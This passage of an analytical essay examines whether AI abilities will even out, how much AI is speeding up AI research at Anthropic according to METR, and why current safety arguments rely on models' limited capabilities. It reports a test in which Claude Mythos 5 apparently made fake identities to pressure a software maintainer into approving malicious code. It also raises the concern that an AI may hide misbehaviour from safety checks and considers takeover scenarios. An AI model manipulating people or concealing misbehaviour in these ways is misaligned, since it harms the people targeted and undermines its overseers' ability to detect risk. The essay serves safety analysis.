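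The calculation overestimates how much a second model adds, because developers tend to neglect the same things. If every model has had too little practice at open-ended work, using two together doesn't improve their judgment. Differences between models are more useful where developers have made different choices, as with Claude's strength in software repair and Gemini's in images.

Tools can completely fill some gaps in a model's abilities, as when GPT-4 wrote code to solve the altered letter puzzles. Abilities such as judgment are harder to get from a tool, because a model with poor judgment may not notice that it needs help or recognise bad advice.

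People could also supply a missing ability. If an AI could hire someone to provide any one of the five, it would need only four of its own, and the probability of success would rise from 0.33 to 0.74. But any person involved might refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. Help also loses some of its value when one party passes it to another, as it did between the chatbots and the public in the Oxford study.

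In misuse, a person is in charge from the start and can combine an AI's strengths with their own. The threat depends on what the person and the AI can do together, so the AI's weaknesses matter only where the person shares them. A chemist who uses an AI for computer security could be more dangerous than either alone, even if the AI knew nothing about chemistry.

### Can AI research fill the gaps?

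Bostrom's argument requires AI to be good at AI research, and programs can check much of that research by measuring, for example, how fast training code runs or how well a new model scores. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has each new model speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

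These figures describe parts of the work, not the overall pace of research. Anthropic's engineers also contributed eight times as much code per person as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

A large gain in one stage of research can have a small effect overall. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

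overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI did half of a team's work 50 times as fast, the team would finish in 0.51 of the original time, which is slightly less than twice as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the team's speed until it took over some of the other half. Uneven capability would therefore slow the research that is supposed to make capability more even. A team might compensate by running many more experiments instead of choosing them well, but experiments need computing power, which Chan and colleagues list as a possible constraint.

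The best measurement of the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgment.

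Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

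METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, so if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes another proposed feedback loop, in which better models bring in more revenue and companies spend it on more computing. That loop may be important later, but it doesn't seem to explain the past year, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

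METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The assessment supports part of Bostrom's argument, since AI does seem to be speeding up AI development, but it doesn't establish that the faster research is filling the gaps. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and considers the connection to wider ability uncertain. Suppose models' judgment is 18 months behind their programming at the old pace of progress. If research on both becomes twice as fast, judgment will reach programming's current level in nine months. But if only programming speeds up, after a year it will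 have made two years of progress at the old pace and judgment only one, so the gap will have grown from 18 months to 30.

Research on judgment is probably harder to speed up, because researchers can't quickly tell whether a new training method has improved it. Models also failed to match a recent human discovery in InnovationEval, which suggests that they can't yet be relied on to find such a method on their own. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety research. They warn that automation could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safeguards, because an AI may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving.

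However, AI does not need good judgment to speed up research into improving its judgment, because researchers can choose the ideas while AI does the rest. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. The November assessment suggests that this speedup has already begun.

### When safety depends on weakness

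Today's models may be safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, so unevenness in those capabilities matters for safety. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They thought the conclusion was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

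An argument from limited capabilities can be sound even if models are excellent at programming, as long as the harm requires another ability that they lack. The argument is only as strong as the evidence that models lack this ability and that the harm requires it. Apollo's failed precursor tests are a reason for caution about that evidence. A model might also work around the weakness, or the next model might not have it.

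Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic's August report covers, has already combined abilities from different fields. Bot Mutiny reports that in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The episode was far less serious than a takeover, but it shows that a model trained heavily on software may also try to manipulate people when that seems useful.

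In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for such research. The second finding makes the first less reassuring, because the models were considered safe mainly because they could not do certain things, and AI may be shortening the time until their successors can.

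### Observations that would favour each side

The antique-loom test, or any other test in a field that no developer had trained for, would provide the most direct evidence on the dispute. Rising scores would support Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that abilities will arrive together, while flat scores would support Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

If models got better at judgment soon after developers bought training material for it, that would suggest judgment is a separate ability that needs separate work. Improvement without such material would favour a general ability. A sharp rise in many unrelated fields at once, in a model whose training had not changed in all of them, would support Soares's version, but by the time anyone saw it, it might be too late to prepare.

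Repeated tests of open-ended work could show whether Kapoor's chasm is widening. The case for separate abilities would weaken if reviewers, ideally without knowing which authors were human, began accepting papers by CRUX agents that had no special training in writing papers. It would strengthen if reviewers kept rejecting the papers while time horizons on checkable tasks kept growing at the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured.

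The most useful evidence for testing the claim that AI research will fill the gaps is inside the companies. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how many of them a company employs and how it divides its spending between people and computing. If AI took over programming but not judgment, researchers would spend a growing share of their time choosing experiments and checking results, and companies would still need them. If AI could also make those judgments, that share should eventually fall, and companies could get equally good results with fewer people deciding what to try. Falling headcount alone would be weaker evidence, because a company might cut its staff to save money or because it overestimated its models.
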